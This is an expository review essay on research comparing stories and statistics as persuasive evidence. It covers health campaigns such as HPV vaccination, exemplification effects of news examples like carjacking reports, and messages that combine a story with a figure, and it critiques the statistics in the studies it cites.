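*Persuasiveness of Statistics and Patients’ and Mothers’ Narratives*, a Japanese trial of messages about the human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccine, provides part of this test. It measured 1,432 people's attitudes to the vaccine and their intentions to have a daughter vaccinated. The average attitude score was 3.10 among those who read only statistics and 2.39 in the control group, and the average intention scores were 2.81 and 2.30. The standard deviations were about 1, so the effect was roughly 0.7 standard deviations on attitudes and 0.5 on intentions.

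Statistics can evidently strengthen people's intentions to act by a substantial amount. Their smaller effect on intentions fits the matching account but is weak evidence for it, because a parent who thinks better of a vaccine may still put off the appointment, whatever kind of message she read. The trial had no story-only group, so it can't show whether a story would have affected intentions more than the statistics did.

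The gaps between statistics and stories on each outcome are probably small, like the overall averages in Allen and Preiss's and Xu's meta-analyses. They could be larger if they ran in opposite directions and cancelled out in the averages. If each gap is about the size of the advantage that Allen and Preiss found for statistics, a campaign that chose the wrong kind of evidence for its aim would be somewhat less persuasive, but the clarity of its leaflets could easily matter more than the kind of evidence in them.

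### How a story could affect intentions more

The pattern is puzzling because beliefs and attitudes normally influence intentions. If a statistic improves people's opinion of a blood pressure check more than a story does, it should also do more to make them plan one.

One solution is that intentions have sources besides beliefs. Hoeken and den Ouden (2019), in *Narrative Health Communication*, describe a standard model in which three things determine an intention: the person's attitude to the behaviour, the perceived norm (whether the person thinks others approve of it) and self-efficacy (whether the person feels able to do it). *The impact of changing attitudes, norms, and self-efficacy* (2015), a meta-analysis of experiments, supports the model. It found that changing people's attitudes altered their intentions by d = 0.50, changing norms by d = 0.41, and changing self-efficacy by d = 0.50.

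A story could therefore do less for attitudes than a statistic and still do more for intentions. Suppose that an improvement of one standard deviation in attitude raises intention by 0.5, and the same improvement in self-efficacy raises it by 0.3. The effects of two invented messages might then look like this:

| Message | Change in attitude | Change in self-efficacy | Resulting change in intention |
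|---|---|---|---|
| Statistic | 0.4 | 0 | 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 |
| Story | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.24 |

Stories could plausibly raise self-efficacy. Hoeken and den Ouden point out that a character can be a role model who shows the audience how to deal with a situation. A story about a woman who has her blood pressure checked on the way to work, and is out of the pharmacy in five minutes, makes the check seem easy. Martin's story describes only what happened to someone who never had treatment, so it doesn't have this effect. Raising self-efficacy can't be a general advantage of stories over statistics, because it depends on the plot.

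The difference between these two plots may matter. In *The impact of supplementary narrative-based information on colorectal cancer screening beliefs*, people's intention to complete a home test for bowel cancer correlated more strongly with self-efficacy, their confidence that they could do the test (0.40), than with how vulnerable they felt to the disease (0.23). These correlations can't show that self-efficacy caused the intention, and people who already plan to do a test may say they feel able to do it. Still, this gives a health campaign some reason to show a character taking the test, not just one who falls ill.

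Perceived norms are a less promising explanation. Rahmani, Montano and colleagues (2025), in *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment*, pooled experiments on stories in radio, television and film. In the eight studies that measured norms, the average effect was only 0.06 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.19 to 0.30. Stories may still change norms, but these studies provide little evidence that they do.

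### Perceived risk

A story may also make people feel more at risk themselves. In *What works best* (2008), De Wit, Das and Vet tried to persuade men who have sex with men to get vaccinated against hepatitis B. Men who read narrative evidence rated their own risk of infection higher than the other groups did, and had a stronger intention to get the vaccine. Perceived risk mediated the effect on intention, meaning that the higher perceived risk statistically explained the stronger intentions.

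This result fits the claim that stories change intentions, but not the claim that statistics do more to change beliefs, because the story seems to have changed the men's intentions by changing their belief about their risk of hepatitis B. De Wit and colleagues suggest that figures about a health risk threaten people's view of themselves and make them defensive, while a story provokes less resistance. The analysis of perceived risk is correlational. The experiment produced the largest effect in Blondé and Girandola's pool, so most stories will probably have a much smaller effect.

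Whether a story appears to change beliefs may depend on how researchers ask about risk. *The narrative bias revisited* (Betsch, Haase and colleagues, 2015) examined how single cases influence judgments of risk when people also have the statistical base rate. Narratives had their strongest effect on a non-numerical measure of risk, which was also the best predictor of intentions. Someone who has read both Martin's story and the figure of 8% might correctly give 8% as the probability of a stroke, but still describe the risk as "very big" and book a check.

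A researcher who asked a reader only for the probability would conclude that the story had changed her intentions but not her beliefs, even if asking how big the risk seemed would have shown a change in both. Questions about general claims can also miss a change in belief. Nearly everyone agrees that smoking causes cancer, including many smokers who don't think they will get it themselves. A story that changes a smoker's mind about his own risk could strengthen his intention to quit without changing his agreement with the general claim. This explanation seems better than a strict division between reasoning and feeling, because it shows how intentions can strengthen while measured beliefs hardly change.

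### Environmental messages

The meta-analysis of environmental messages by Choi and colleagues partly supports the 2014 pattern. Narratives raised intentions, which fits the pattern. They also raised perceived risk, which suggests that De Wit and colleagues' result isn't limited to hepatitis B. If people see a flood as a greater danger after watching a film about a family who lost their home, they may plan to buy insurance for that reason.

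Zebregs and colleagues found a general advantage for statistics on attitudes, whereas Choi and colleagues found that the effect of statistics on attitudes depended on the conditions. Explicit statistical messages also raised perceived risk and intention. "Explicit" presumably means that a message states its point outright rather than leaving readers to work it out. If so, a graph of rising sea levels may do little to change a homeowner's plans unless someone adds that her street will probably flood within twenty years. Narratives were effective even when they weren't explicit, perhaps because readers can work out the point of a story about a flooded kitchen for themselves.

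This suggests that statistics sometimes fail to change intentions because readers don't see what the numbers mean for them. A writer could fix that problem without adding a story. Video also strengthened the effect of narratives on perceived risk, and longer messages influenced behavioural outcomes more than shorter ones, so comparing a long film with a short table of figures could mislead.

### Stories change beliefs too

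Stories can change beliefs even when statistics change them more. Suppose that people who read nothing score 5.0 on a nine-point scale of belief, people who read a story score 5.7, and people who read a statistic score 6.0. The statistic beats the story by 0.3 of a point, but the story has raised belief by 0.7. An experiment without the group that read nothing would show only the 0.3-point difference, and a careless reader might conclude that the story hadn't changed beliefs.

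To measure how much a story changes beliefs, researchers have to compare it with no message or an unrelated one. In *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives*, Braddock and Dillard (2016) found an effect of r = 0.17 on beliefs, from 37 results and 7,376 people. The effect was r = 0.19 on attitudes and 0.17 on intentions. These effects are small, but larger than the average differences between stories and statistics in the direct comparisons.

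Rahmani and colleagues describe the comparison groups in this meta-analysis as control conditions, while Hoeken and den Ouden write that some studies compared a narrative with an equivalent non-narrative message. If some comparison groups did read such a message, the effect of 0.17 probably understates how much a story changes beliefs compared with no message.

Rahmani and colleagues separated the two comparisons. They collected 377 findings from 77 experiments published from 2009 onwards, with 24,380 people in 12 countries. The stories included radio dramas, television series and feature films, some made to educate and others purely to entertain. The comparison group received no message or an unrelated one in 63 experiments, and a non-narrative message with equivalent content in the other 14. The table shows the average effects in standard deviations, next to Braddock and Dillard's results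 converted from r to d.

| Outcome | Braddock and Dillard | Rahmani and colleagues: story against no message or an unrelated one | Rahmani and colleagues: story against an equivalent non-narrative message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.01 |
| Attitudes | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Intentions | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| Behaviour | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.14 |

Both meta-analyses found that stories changed beliefs about as much as they changed intentions. If stories worked mainly through feeling, and feeling mattered much more for intentions than for beliefs, we would expect a clear difference. The matching account could still be right if intentions are harder to change than beliefs, because equal effects would then mean that stories are especially good at changing intentions, but these results aren't evidence of that. Different studies also measured different outcomes here, as they may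 have done in the 2014 meta-analysis.

None of the averages in the last column differs reliably from zero. The average for attitudes looks large, but its 95% interval, from −0.54 to 1.43, is too wide to show which kind of message is better. The interval for beliefs, from −0.32 to 0.34, is compatible with a modest advantage for either stories or statistics. The most relevant comparison for the 2014 pattern is between the averages for beliefs (0.01) and intentions (0.11). Stories do slightly better on intentions, as Zebregs and colleagues would expect, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

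The non-narrative messages in these 14 experiments also weren't necessarily statistical. One of the experiments that Hoeken and den Ouden describe compared a factual film about cervical cancer with a drama, and the drama improved women's knowledge and attitudes more. Stories can therefore sometimes teach facts better than direct explanation, at least to people who watch the whole film.

An hour-long drama is much longer than most anecdotes in leaflets, which take up a sentence or two. A film has time to introduce a character viewers like, show her making a decision and explain the medical facts through her doctor. Much of its effect may come from its length and the information it contains, so a short anecdote may have a much smaller effect. These results show that stories can change beliefs, but they don't show that an anecdote as short as the one about Martin and his toast would have an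 effect of 0.3.

The choice of comparison also matters in research on misinformation. According to *Changing beliefs or changing behavior*, a review of how beliefs lead to behaviour, studies that report benefits from narrative corrections often compare them with no correction rather than a factual one. Such studies support publishing corrections, but they don't show that writing them as stories works better than stating the facts.

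### From intention to behaviour

A story's advantage on intentions matters to a health campaign mainly if people act on those intentions. Hoeken and den Ouden cite a finding from 2002 that people act on their health intentions in only 53% of cases. If 500 of 1,000 people plan to have their blood pressure checked after reading a story, and 400 of another 1,000 plan to after reading a statistic, the story has an advantage of 100 people. At that rate, 265 people in the story group and 212 in the statistic group would have the check, which reduces the advantage to 53.

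Even that calculation assumes that an intention formed after a story is as firm as one formed after a statistic. A reader frightened by Martin's stroke on Monday may feel much calmer by Saturday, when the pharmacy is open, and a reader with a settled belief about her risk might be more likely to go. But the story could also produce the firmer intention if the story's reader remembers Martin every time she makes toast.

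In *The theory of planned behaviour and discrete food choices*, a meta-analysis, intentions had a correlation of 0.45 with what people ate, which is about a fifth of the variation in behaviour. Part of that may reflect habit, since people who always eat fruit will also say that they intend to. Experiments are better evidence of what happens when a message changes someone's mind. In *The impact of changing attitudes, norms, and self-efficacy*, changing attitudes moved intentions by d = 0.50 and behaviour by d = 0.37. Changing self-efficacy had nearly the same effect on both, at 0.50 for intentions and 0.46 for behaviour. A story that shows people how to do something may therefore change behaviour more than one that only makes them want to do it.

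A gain in knowledge may have even less influence on behaviour. *Determinants of behaviour and their efficacy as targets of behavioural change interventions* (Albarracín, Fayaz-Farkhad and Granados Samayoa, 2024) reviewed meta-analyses from many fields and found that, among campaigns that try to change something in individuals, those targeting knowledge had the least impact on behaviour, followed by those targeting general skills and then general attitudes. If statistics are best at changing what people believe about the world in general, that advantage may not help a vaccination campaign. It matters much more to a surgeon who wants a patient to understand the risks of an operation before deciding, because the surgeon isn't trying to push the patient towards either choice.

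Studies that measured behaviour directly found that stories change it. Braddock and Dillard found an effect of r = 0.23, although from only five results. Rahmani and colleagues found an effect of 0.21 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.41. Stories had an advantage of 0.14 over equivalent non-narrative messages, but the interval runs from −0.16 to 0.44, so it is unclear which kind of message changes behaviour more.

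Stories may also have weaker effects in ordinary life than in a laboratory. Across all outcomes, Rahmani and colleagues found an average effect of 0.32 in laboratory experiments and 0.11 in field experiments, where it did not differ reliably from zero. Unlike laboratory participants, people at home can talk through a film or leave the room. But the field studies often covered different topics, so the setting may not explain the whole gap.

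However, Taylor and Thompson's point about attention applies here too, because a television drama may reach people who would never watch a lecture on the same subject. Participants in several experiments enjoyed the narrative more than the factual version. But none of the 14 direct comparisons let people choose whether to watch, so they don't measure how large this advantage is.

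## News examples and judgments of how common a problem is

News reports are usually meant to inform rather than persuade, but their examples can still change how common people think a problem is. Journalists often illustrate an issue with a few individual cases, which communication researchers call exemplars. For instance, an article on unemployment might describe a welder who has just lost his job.

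The communication researcher Dolf Zillmann developed exemplification theory to explain how examples in news reports affect audiences, and set it out with Hans-Bernd Brosius in a 2000 book, *Exemplification in Communication*. Its central claim is that people estimate how common something is from the mix of cases in a report, even when the report also gives the true share. Suppose four of the five residents in a report on a new tram line oppose it. Readers will tend to think that most of the town opposes it, even if the report mentions a survey in which 60% were in favour.

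This claim is narrower than Nisbett and Ross's because it concerns only one kind of belief. It is also easier to test, because an experimenter who asks people what share of farms are failing can compare their answers with the true share, whereas attitudes to drinking have no correct value.

### Experiments with the true figure in the report

In 1994, Brosius and Anke Bathelt varied the mix of examples and the stated figures separately, so that the two could conflict. In the encyclopedia article *News Effects*, Zillmann cites their work among many experiments in which people based their judgments on the mix of examples even when the figures supported the opposite conclusion.

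*Effects of exemplification in news reports on the perception of social issues* (Zillmann, Gibson and colleagues, 1996) tested three versions of a report on the minority of American family farms that were in trouble. One described only failing farms, another described failing and successful farms in their true proportions, and a third blended the two approaches. All three also gave general information about how many farms were failing. Readers of the representative mix estimated the number of failing farms most accurately, and readers of the version with only failures did so least accurately. The same pattern appeared one or two weeks later.

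Readers of the representative mix could have made roughly accurate estimates just by counting the cases, so their accuracy doesn't show that they used the general information.

Gibson and Zillmann (1994) ran the best-known experiment, reported in *Exaggerated Versus Representative Exemplification in News Reports*. They wrote a magazine article about carjacking that described how often victims were harmed, either in percentages or in words.

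| Outcome for the victim | Share in percentages | Share in words |
|---|---|---|
| Death | Less than 1% | Extremely rare |
| Crippling injury | About 4% | Rather rare |
| Minor injury | About 20% | Fairly frequent |
| Trivial injury | About 75% | Very frequent and typical |

Each article also described two carjackings in vivid detail, both with the same outcome. Four possible outcomes and two ways of giving the shares made eight versions. Some people answered questions shortly after reading and others a week later.

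People who read the version of the article with two deaths considered carjacking a more serious national problem than readers of any other version did, and they grossly overestimated how many victims die. Giving frequencies as percentages did no more to reduce the effect on perceived seriousness than describing them in words. Readers also found the fatal cases more upsetting, but they did not rate that version as less accurate, even though death is the rarest outcome of a carjacking.

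The examples made a large difference to readers' estimates without replacing everything else that readers knew or assumed. Both victims in the examples died, so anyone who simply copied the mix of examples would have answered 100%. *Effects of Danger Exemplification on Risk Perception and Protective Behavior* (Zillmann, 2020) charts the estimates of fatalities on a scale that ends at 20%. If readers took a weighted average of the stated 1% and the 100% in the examples, an estimate of 20% would give the examples a weight of 19/99, or about a fifth. Some readers may instead have ignored the stated figure and adjusted an earlier guess of their own.

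Zillmann expects the influence of examples to grow with time because people remember them better than figures, but the evidence is mixed. The effect in the farming experiment was stable, and so was the effect of the fatal carjackings on perceived seriousness. But *News Effects* reports that people's misperception of the danger of carjacking grew markedly over the week. Perhaps the estimates of deaths changed while the ratings of seriousness did not.

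### How examples could shift an estimate

The theory relies partly on the availability heuristic, as Nisbett and Ross's argument did. A reader estimating carjacking deaths may remember the two victims long after forgetting the table of percentages.

Part of this account is that people take the ease of remembering examples as a sign that something is common, and psychologists disagree about how well the evidence supports this. In the classic test, from 1991, participants wrote down either six or twelve examples of their own assertiveness and then rated how assertive they were. People who struggled to find twelve may conclude that they aren't very assertive, even though they listed more examples. Weingarten and Hutchinson (2017) pooled such experiments and found a medium-sized effect on judgments. But Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate* (2021), a reanalysis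 of the same literature, puts the effect close to zero after allowing for publication bias. Exemplification theory could hold without that effect, because people might base an estimate on the cases they remember, whether or not remembering them felt easy.

A second shortcut is representativeness, which in classic research on judgment means judging how likely something is by how well it matches a stereotype. Worrell (2006), in *Exemplification of Health Messages in the Media*, applies it more specifically to news, where people treat the few concrete cases they can recall as a fair sample of all cases and give little weight to an abstract figure.

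Zillmann also assumes that people keep a rough count of the events they come across, mostly without being aware of it. Someone who reads about four failing farms and one successful one would then sense that failure is common. The assumption fits the farming experiment well, because its versions differed in the mix of failures and successes.

Aust and Zillmann (1996), in *Effects of Victim Exemplification in Television News on Viewer Perception*, made news stories about food poisoning and handgun violence with no victims, calm victims or very upset victims. Viewers who saw upset victims of salmonella thought themselves at greater risk of getting it from fast food than viewers who saw calm victims or none. Counting can't explain the difference between upset and calm victims, because a patient who cries is still only one patient. Fear or sympathy must also have affected viewers' judgments, perhaps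 by making the victims easier to remember or by making the illness seem worse rather than more common.

### Why a chosen case shows so little

News examples are not a fair sample, so they are not a reliable guide to how common a problem is. A reporter who wants a fatal carjacking for her article will look for one and find it, whether such deaths are common or rare.

Suppose that a country has 20,000 carjackings a year. If 0.1% are fatal, there are 20 deaths, and if 10% are fatal, there are 2,000. A reporter can easily find two victims in either case, so finding them does nothing to show which rate is correct. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a belief in the light of evidence, makes this precise:

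odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if deaths are common / probability of the evidence if deaths are rare)

The table applies the rule to several kinds of evidence. "Common" means that 10% of carjackings are fatal, and "rare" means that 0.1% are.

| Evidence | Probability if common | Probability if rare | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reporter looks for two fatal cases and finds them | About 1 | About 1 | 1 |
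| One carjacking, drawn at random, was fatal | 0.1 | 0.001 | 100 |
| Two carjackings, drawn at random, were both fatal | 0.01 | 0.000001 | 10,000 |
| Ten carjackings, drawn at random, were all non-fatal | 0.35 | 0.99 | 0.35 |

If a reader thinks the odds are 9 to 1 that deaths are rare, the reporter's two victims should not change those odds, but a single fatal case drawn at random should change them to about 11 to 1 that deaths are common. The main problem with news examples is therefore how they are selected, rather than how few there are. Even two hundred fatal cases should leave the odds unchanged if the reporter searched for deaths and had plenty to choose from.

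A chosen case shows that the event can happen. Chosen cases can also set a lower limit on the number of events, since a reporter who finds fifty different victims shows that there are at least fifty. Neither fact helps much in estimating a percentage.

A representative mix of examples, like the one in the farming experiment, avoids misleading readers only if the journalist already knows the true share and chooses cases to match it. It is also impractical for rare events, because showing a 1% death rate through examples would take 99 survivors for every victim. If an article had room for only two cases, the fairest choice would be two people with trivial injuries, but few editors would print that.

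Readers may trust the examples because they expect a writer to choose typical ones. This expectation is sensible in ordinary conversation. If a friend asks what your commute is like, you describe a normal morning. Schwarz et al. (1987) tested a related idea by giving participants descriptions of a person's character that were of no use for the judgment they had to make. Participants relied more on the description, and less on the base rate, when they thought a psychologist had written it than when they thought a computer had drawn the information at random. They seem to have assumed that a psychologist would include only what mattered.

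On this explanation, readers of the carjacking article made a reasonable but false assumption about the writer. This can't fully explain why people generalise from examples, because Hamill and colleagues' readers generalised from a woman on welfare even after the experimenters told them she was atypical.

People may also fail to consider where their examples came from. Shrum, Wyer and O'Guinn (1998) found that heavy television viewers' beliefs about society were closer to what appears on television than light viewers' beliefs were. Using priming, which brings an idea to mind before people answer, they traced this to viewers not discounting examples from television. A man who has watched hundreds of courtroom dramas may overestimate the number of lawyers in the country, even though he would readily agree that television doesn't show occupations in their true proportions.

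### What the pooled results measure

Researchers use "exemplification effect" for more than one outcome. Scherr, Müller and Fast (2013) define it as examples influencing both people's own opinions and their impression of public opinion more than base rates do. A news report could change one without the other, for example by convincing a reader that her neighbours dislike a planned tram line while leaving her as keen on it as before.

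Bigsby, Bigman and Martinez Gonzalez (2019) pooled 26 results from 5,480 people on persuasion outcomes, such as attitudes and intentions. Messages with examples were more persuasive than comparison messages, with an average effect of 0.26. This is good evidence that examples can help a message persuade, but it doesn't measure how much they distort people's estimates of how common a problem is.

The result also doesn't show that examples beat statistics. Some of the comparison messages contained base rates and others just had no example, so part of the advantage may come from including any example at all. That would explain why the advantage is so much larger than Xu's average of almost zero, which came only from direct comparisons of stories and statistics. Bigsby and colleagues also acknowledge the criticism that many of the theory's predictions and assumptions lack empirical support.

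A 2020 meta-analysis covered the effects of news examples on both perceptions and personal judgments. The effects seemed strongest on judgments about the state of the world, such as how common something is or what the public thinks. This fits the theory's central claim better than it fits the idea that examples change people's own opinions. However, the effects became less robust when the analysis accounted for measurements that depended on one another.

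Such dependence can make weak evidence look strong. Suppose each person in a study answers five questions about carjacking, and the answers have a correlation of 0.6. The variance of each person's average is then (1 + 4 × 0.6) / 5 = 0.68 times that of a single answer, but an analysis that treats the answers as independent would put it at 0.20 times. The true standard error is therefore √(0.68 / 0.20), or about 1.8, times as large as that analysis would give. An average effect of 0.20 with an apparent margin of error of ±0.15 would really have a margin of about ±0.28, so zero would be a plausible value.

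Evidence from outside the laboratory is less favourable to the theory. The psychologist Thorsten Pachur reanalysed an influential 1978 study of how people judge the frequency of causes of death, along with two later studies. According to a press release from the Technische Universität München, he confirmed that news reports cover dramatic deaths too often and unspectacular ones too rarely, and that people in the 1978 study had misjudged how common spectacular risks are. But his analysis cast doubt on the usual assumption about how such risks affect people's perceptions.

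This is consistent with the experiments. Participants who have just read one article on carjacking may have little other information, whereas people judging how many die of heart disease can also draw on the deaths of relatives and neighbours. The experiments show that a report's examples can distort an estimate, but years of biased coverage may distort the public's estimates less than Zillmann's results suggest.

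### When people use the figures

Precise numbers seem the obvious remedy, but they did not work in the carjacking experiment. Research on base-rate neglect offers some other ideas.

In a famous problem, one person in 1,000 has a disease, and a test for it wrongly gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. Doctors have to estimate the chance that a patient who tests positive is ill. If the test never misses a case, then among 1,000 people the one sick person will test positive and so will about 50 healthy people, so the chance is about 1 in 51, or 2%. Simply Psychology's *Base Rate Fallacy* reports that 45% of a sample of Harvard clinicians answered 95%. It adds that people do better when the problem uses natural frequencies, which are counts like the ones in this calculation, and also when a statistic comes with a causal story.

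Being good with numbers should help with the medical problem, but it is less clear that it would help readers of the carjacking article. The figure "less than 1%" already answered the question about deaths, so readers didn't have to combine it with anything else. Those who got the question wrong had probably forgotten the figure, skipped it or not believed it. A causal explanation might help with all three. For example, a journalist could write that few carjackings end in death because most thieves want to drive away quickly, which gives readers a reason to believe the figure and a way to remember it.

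The figure's position may also matter. Zillmann notes in *News Effects* that people recall items at the beginning or end of a news broadcast better than items in the middle. If the same is true within an article, a percentage in the eighth paragraph, between two violent scenes, is in one of the worst places for recall. But the finding concerns whole news items, so it is only weak evidence about where to put a number in an article.

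People may also pay more attention to figures that help them make a decision. In a 1997 experiment by Krupat and colleagues, the base rate influenced people's evaluations of cars more than a single case did. Nisbett and Ross had expected the opposite in their example of a buyer and a colleague's new car. Zillmann's explanation is that reliable figures are especially informative for someone choosing a car.

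Worrell tested this explanation with news stories about anxiety caused by smoking. She varied how useful the information was and compared students who considered the issue important with students who didn't. She expected examples to have unusually little influence when usefulness and importance were both high. Instead, examples had a clear effect when both were high and when both were low. The effect disappeared only when one was high and the other low, which no theory had predicted. Either usefulness matters in a more complicated way than Zillmann thought, or the pattern arose by chance.

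### From estimates to opinions on policy

Even a large error about how common a problem is may make little difference to what people want the government to do. Someone who favours long sentences for carjackers might favour them whether 1% or 10% of victims die, because she thinks threatening a driver with a gun is bad enough to deserve them. A change in her estimate would affect her opinion only if that opinion depended on how often victims die and the change were large enough.

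Suppose examples in a news story raise 1,000 readers' estimates of a crime's death rate from 1% to 10%. If 300 of them use that rate to decide what sentences they favor, and a third of those 300 would change their minds somewhere between 1% and 10%, then 100 readers will change their views on sentencing. The other 900 will favor the same sentences as before, although the average estimate has risen tenfold.

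News images can change some judgments of personal risk. In an experiment by Zillmann and Su-lin Gan, people watched a health newscast that recommended sun-block lotion and showed either mild or shocking images of skin cancer. Two weeks later, those who had seen the shocking images rated the risk as higher, both for the public and for themselves, and were more committed to using the lotion. The effect may not extend to views on prison sentences or taxes, because these also involve values, party loyalties and other people's money, while sun-block costs little and viewers can decide for themselves whether to use it.

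The evidence that news examples affect policy is much weaker. In *News Effects*, Zillmann describes the belief that images of starving children in Somalia in the early 1990s upset American viewers so much that public pressure drove the government to intervene. That may be true, but it is one case, and people remember it because the government acted. An estimate of how often such images change policy would also have to count the many other famines that produced terrible pictures but no intervention.

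## Stories and statistics in the same message

Most leaflets, charity appeals and news reports contain both figures and individual cases, but most experiments compare one with the other. A health charity whose leaflet already gives the 8% risk of a stroke will often want to know whether adding Martin's story would make the leaflet more or less persuasive.

A message with both a story and a figure should persuade more than a message with either alone, if each makes up for the other's weakness. Someone who reads only about Martin may suspect that the charity picked an unusual patient, and the figure addresses that doubt. The story makes clear what a stroke does to a person, which a reader may not learn from the figure.

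Small and colleagues predicted the opposite for charity appeals. They expected an appeal with both a story and figures to raise less than the story alone, because they thought figures make people more calculating, which weakens the sympathy that leads them to give. Alternatively, readers may rely on whichever evidence they find easier to use and ignore the rest, in which case adding the other kind would make no difference. Readers in the news experiments who followed the examples despite the stated figures seem to have relied on the easier evidence in this way.

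### Beating one kind of evidence or the better one

Combining a story with a statistic is worth the extra work only if the combined message persuades readers more than either one alone. Suppose readers' average agreement with a claim is 5.0 after a message with no evidence, 5.2 after a story, 5.8 after a statistic and 5.8 after both. A researcher who compared only the story with the combined message would find a gain of 0.6 of a point and recommend using both. But a writer who already has the statistic would gain nothing by adding the story.

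If the two effects added up fully, the combined message would score 5.0 + 0.2 + 0.8 = 6.0. If it scored 5.9, the story would still help, but less than it does alone. Only an experiment with all four versions can test whether the effects add up fully.

*Testing the Persuasiveness of Evidence* (Allen, Bruflat and colleagues, 2000) reports such an experiment with 1,270 students at an American university. It used four versions of each of 15 messages, on topics such as the validity of a college entrance test and women's use of cosmetics. The students then answered five questions about whether they accepted the conclusion. The last column of the table gives the averages converted into d.

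| Version | Average attitude | Standard deviation | Advantage over no evidence (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence | 17.22 | 5.11 | |
| Story | 17.32 | 4.99 | 0.02 |
| Statistic | 17.58 | 5.21 | 0.07 |
| Both | 17.91 | 5.16 | 0.13 |

Allen and colleagues concluded that persuaders should combine stories and statistics. The average scores followed the order they predicted, but the differences were tiny. The combined version scored only slightly higher than the statistics-only version (d of about 0.06), so a random reader of the combined version would score higher than a random reader of the other about 52% of the time.

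The researchers tested only whether the four averages rose in the predicted order, and reported a correlation of 0.081. A test like this can give a positive result even when the story adds nothing to the statistic. Averages of 17.2, 17.3, 17.9 and 17.9 would have given stronger evidence of a rising order than the real results did.

If the four groups were about the same size, the 95% interval for the combined version's advantage over the statistic runs from about −0.09 to 0.22. Even its advantage over no evidence is not quite statistically significant. The published averages imply a correlation of about 0.05, not 0.081. Researchers would need nearly 4,000 readers per group to detect an advantage of 0.06 four times out of five.

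All four versions of each message in the experiment were about equally long. This is a strength, because a longer combined message might be more persuasive just because it gives people more to read and more reasons to agree. But fitting both kinds of evidence into the same space leaves less room for each, so the result applies best to writers with a fixed length and less well to those who could add a page.

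### Perceived risk and the HPV vaccine

In a 2015 experiment, Nan and colleagues gave 174 college students who had not had the HPV vaccine a message with statistics, a story, or both. Students who read both thought they were at greater risk of catching HPV than students who read only one. The combined message affected their intention to get a free vaccine indirectly, through this perceived risk. Students who saw a greater risk also had stronger intentions.

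Pot, Van Keulen and colleagues (2019), in *Mothers' Perceptions of their Daughters' Susceptibility to HPV-related Risk Factors*, did not find this advantage. They studied 375 Dutch mothers whose daughters were about to be invited for vaccination. All the mothers read general information about HPV. One group then read statistics, including an estimate that vaccinating every girl would prevent 300 of 600 cases of cervical cancer a year. A second group read the story of Anne, who had cervical cancer at 30, a third read both, and a fourth read neither.

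The mothers rated their daughter's chance of catching HPV without the vaccine on a scale from 1 to 7. *Mothers' Perceptions of their Daughters' Susceptibility to HPV-related Risk Factors*, The Communication Initiative's summary of the study, gives an average of 4.11 among those who had read the statistics and 3.73 among those who hadn't. It lists standard deviations of about 0.1, but these are almost certainly standard errors, which would make d about 0.3. Anne's story had no reliable effect, with or without the statistics. The statistics raised perceived risk but did not strengthen the mothers' intention to have their daughters vaccinated.

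The combined message had an advantage in this experiment because it gave mothers twice as much risk information as the statistics or the story alone, each of which was about 300 words long. Longer messages evidently aren't always more persuasive. But with only about 94 mothers per group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. Even if the story had changed the effect of the statistics by 0.4 standard deviations, the researchers would have detected it only about half the time.

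The stories may explain why the two results differ. The students in Nan and colleagues' study were judging their own risk, while the Dutch mothers had to apply the story of Anne, a 30-year-old woman, to their adolescent daughters. The mothers found it harder to imagine their daughter getting HPV after reading Anne's story than after reading the statistics, so adding it to the statistics may have had little effect. The students' result is also less certain than it looks, because the 174 participants were split into small groups across several messages.

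A trial that measured vaccination is more encouraging. Hopfer tested messages on 404 college women aged 18 to 26 and reported that 22% of those who received narratives from both peers and medical experts got the vaccine, compared with 12% of the controls. Pot and colleagues class this as a message with both stories and statistics, and describe the controls as receiving messages without personal stories. The difference is large for a message, but it doesn't show what the statistics contributed, and the medical experts may have mattered more than the stories.

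Recent research doesn't settle whether stories and statistics persuade better together. FSU College of Medicine's *Impact of Cancer Survivor Narratives on HPV Vaccination* describes a 2025 experiment in which 948 American parents of unvaccinated children watched either a factual video or one of three videos about a person. Parents who watched a cancer survivor's story had stronger intentions to vaccinate. That is a reason to consider using such a story, but it doesn't show whether combining the story with the facts would have worked better. Musolff and colleagues found that stories added to the influence of an analyst's recommendation, but this doesn't show that they would add to the influence of a statistic.

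### A realistic letter

Experiments usually give people messages that have little to do with their lives. Hornikx (2018), in *Combining Anecdotal and Statistical Evidence in Real-Life Discourse*, instead showed 286 residents of two Dutch cities letters that looked as if they came from their own city council. He approached the residents in places such as the railway station. One letter announced that litter bags would cost €1 more, and the other proposed a deposit of €0.15 on drink bottles. Both claimed the higher price would make the city cleaner.

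Every letter supported the claim with the example of another town where the measure had worked. Half of the letters also cited a government test of the measure in 14 towns, all of which had seen an improvement within a year. Adding this statistic had no reliable effect on beliefs or attitudes. Among people who said how they would vote, 63.6% supported the proposal after reading both kinds of evidence, compared with 61.3% after reading the example alone.

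The reported test implies a 95% interval of roughly −11 to 15 percentage points for that difference, so the statistic could have had an effect large enough to matter in a local vote. The statistic also gave readers little information, since they learned how many towns had improved but not by how much. No letter had the statistic without the example, so the experiment tests only whether the two together persuade more than the example alone, not whether they persuade more than the better of the two alone.

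Hornikx also examined whether people understood how the example was related to the statistic. He asked those who had read both what they thought the other 13 towns were like. Only 45% gave answers suggesting they understood, for instance that the towns were probably a cross-section of the country. About half didn't answer at all, perhaps because the question was odd. Still, readers can't take reassurance from a statistic that a case is typical unless they connect the two, and many may not do so unprompted.

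### When figures lower donations

In Small and colleagues' third study, adding the figures on food shortages to Rokia's letter cut the average donation by 40%, from $2.38 to $1.43. The combined letter did not raise reliably more than the figures alone.

Small and colleagues think the drop occurred because calculation made people rely less on their feelings about Rokia. They add that the figures may have reminded people of the many others who would get nothing, or made rescuing one child seem trivial compared with the size of the crisis. They also cite an earlier experiment by Kogut and Ritov, in which people gave less when they could compare a single child with a group than when they saw only one or the other.

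The choice of figures may have caused part of the problem. Rokia lived in Mali, but the figures were about Malawi, Zambia, Angola and Ethiopia, so they were not evidence that her situation was typical, and her story didn't illustrate them. The money would still go to Rokia, so it would not help any of the people the figures described. A figure about hungry children in Mali, or about how many meals a dollar buys, might not have had the same effect.

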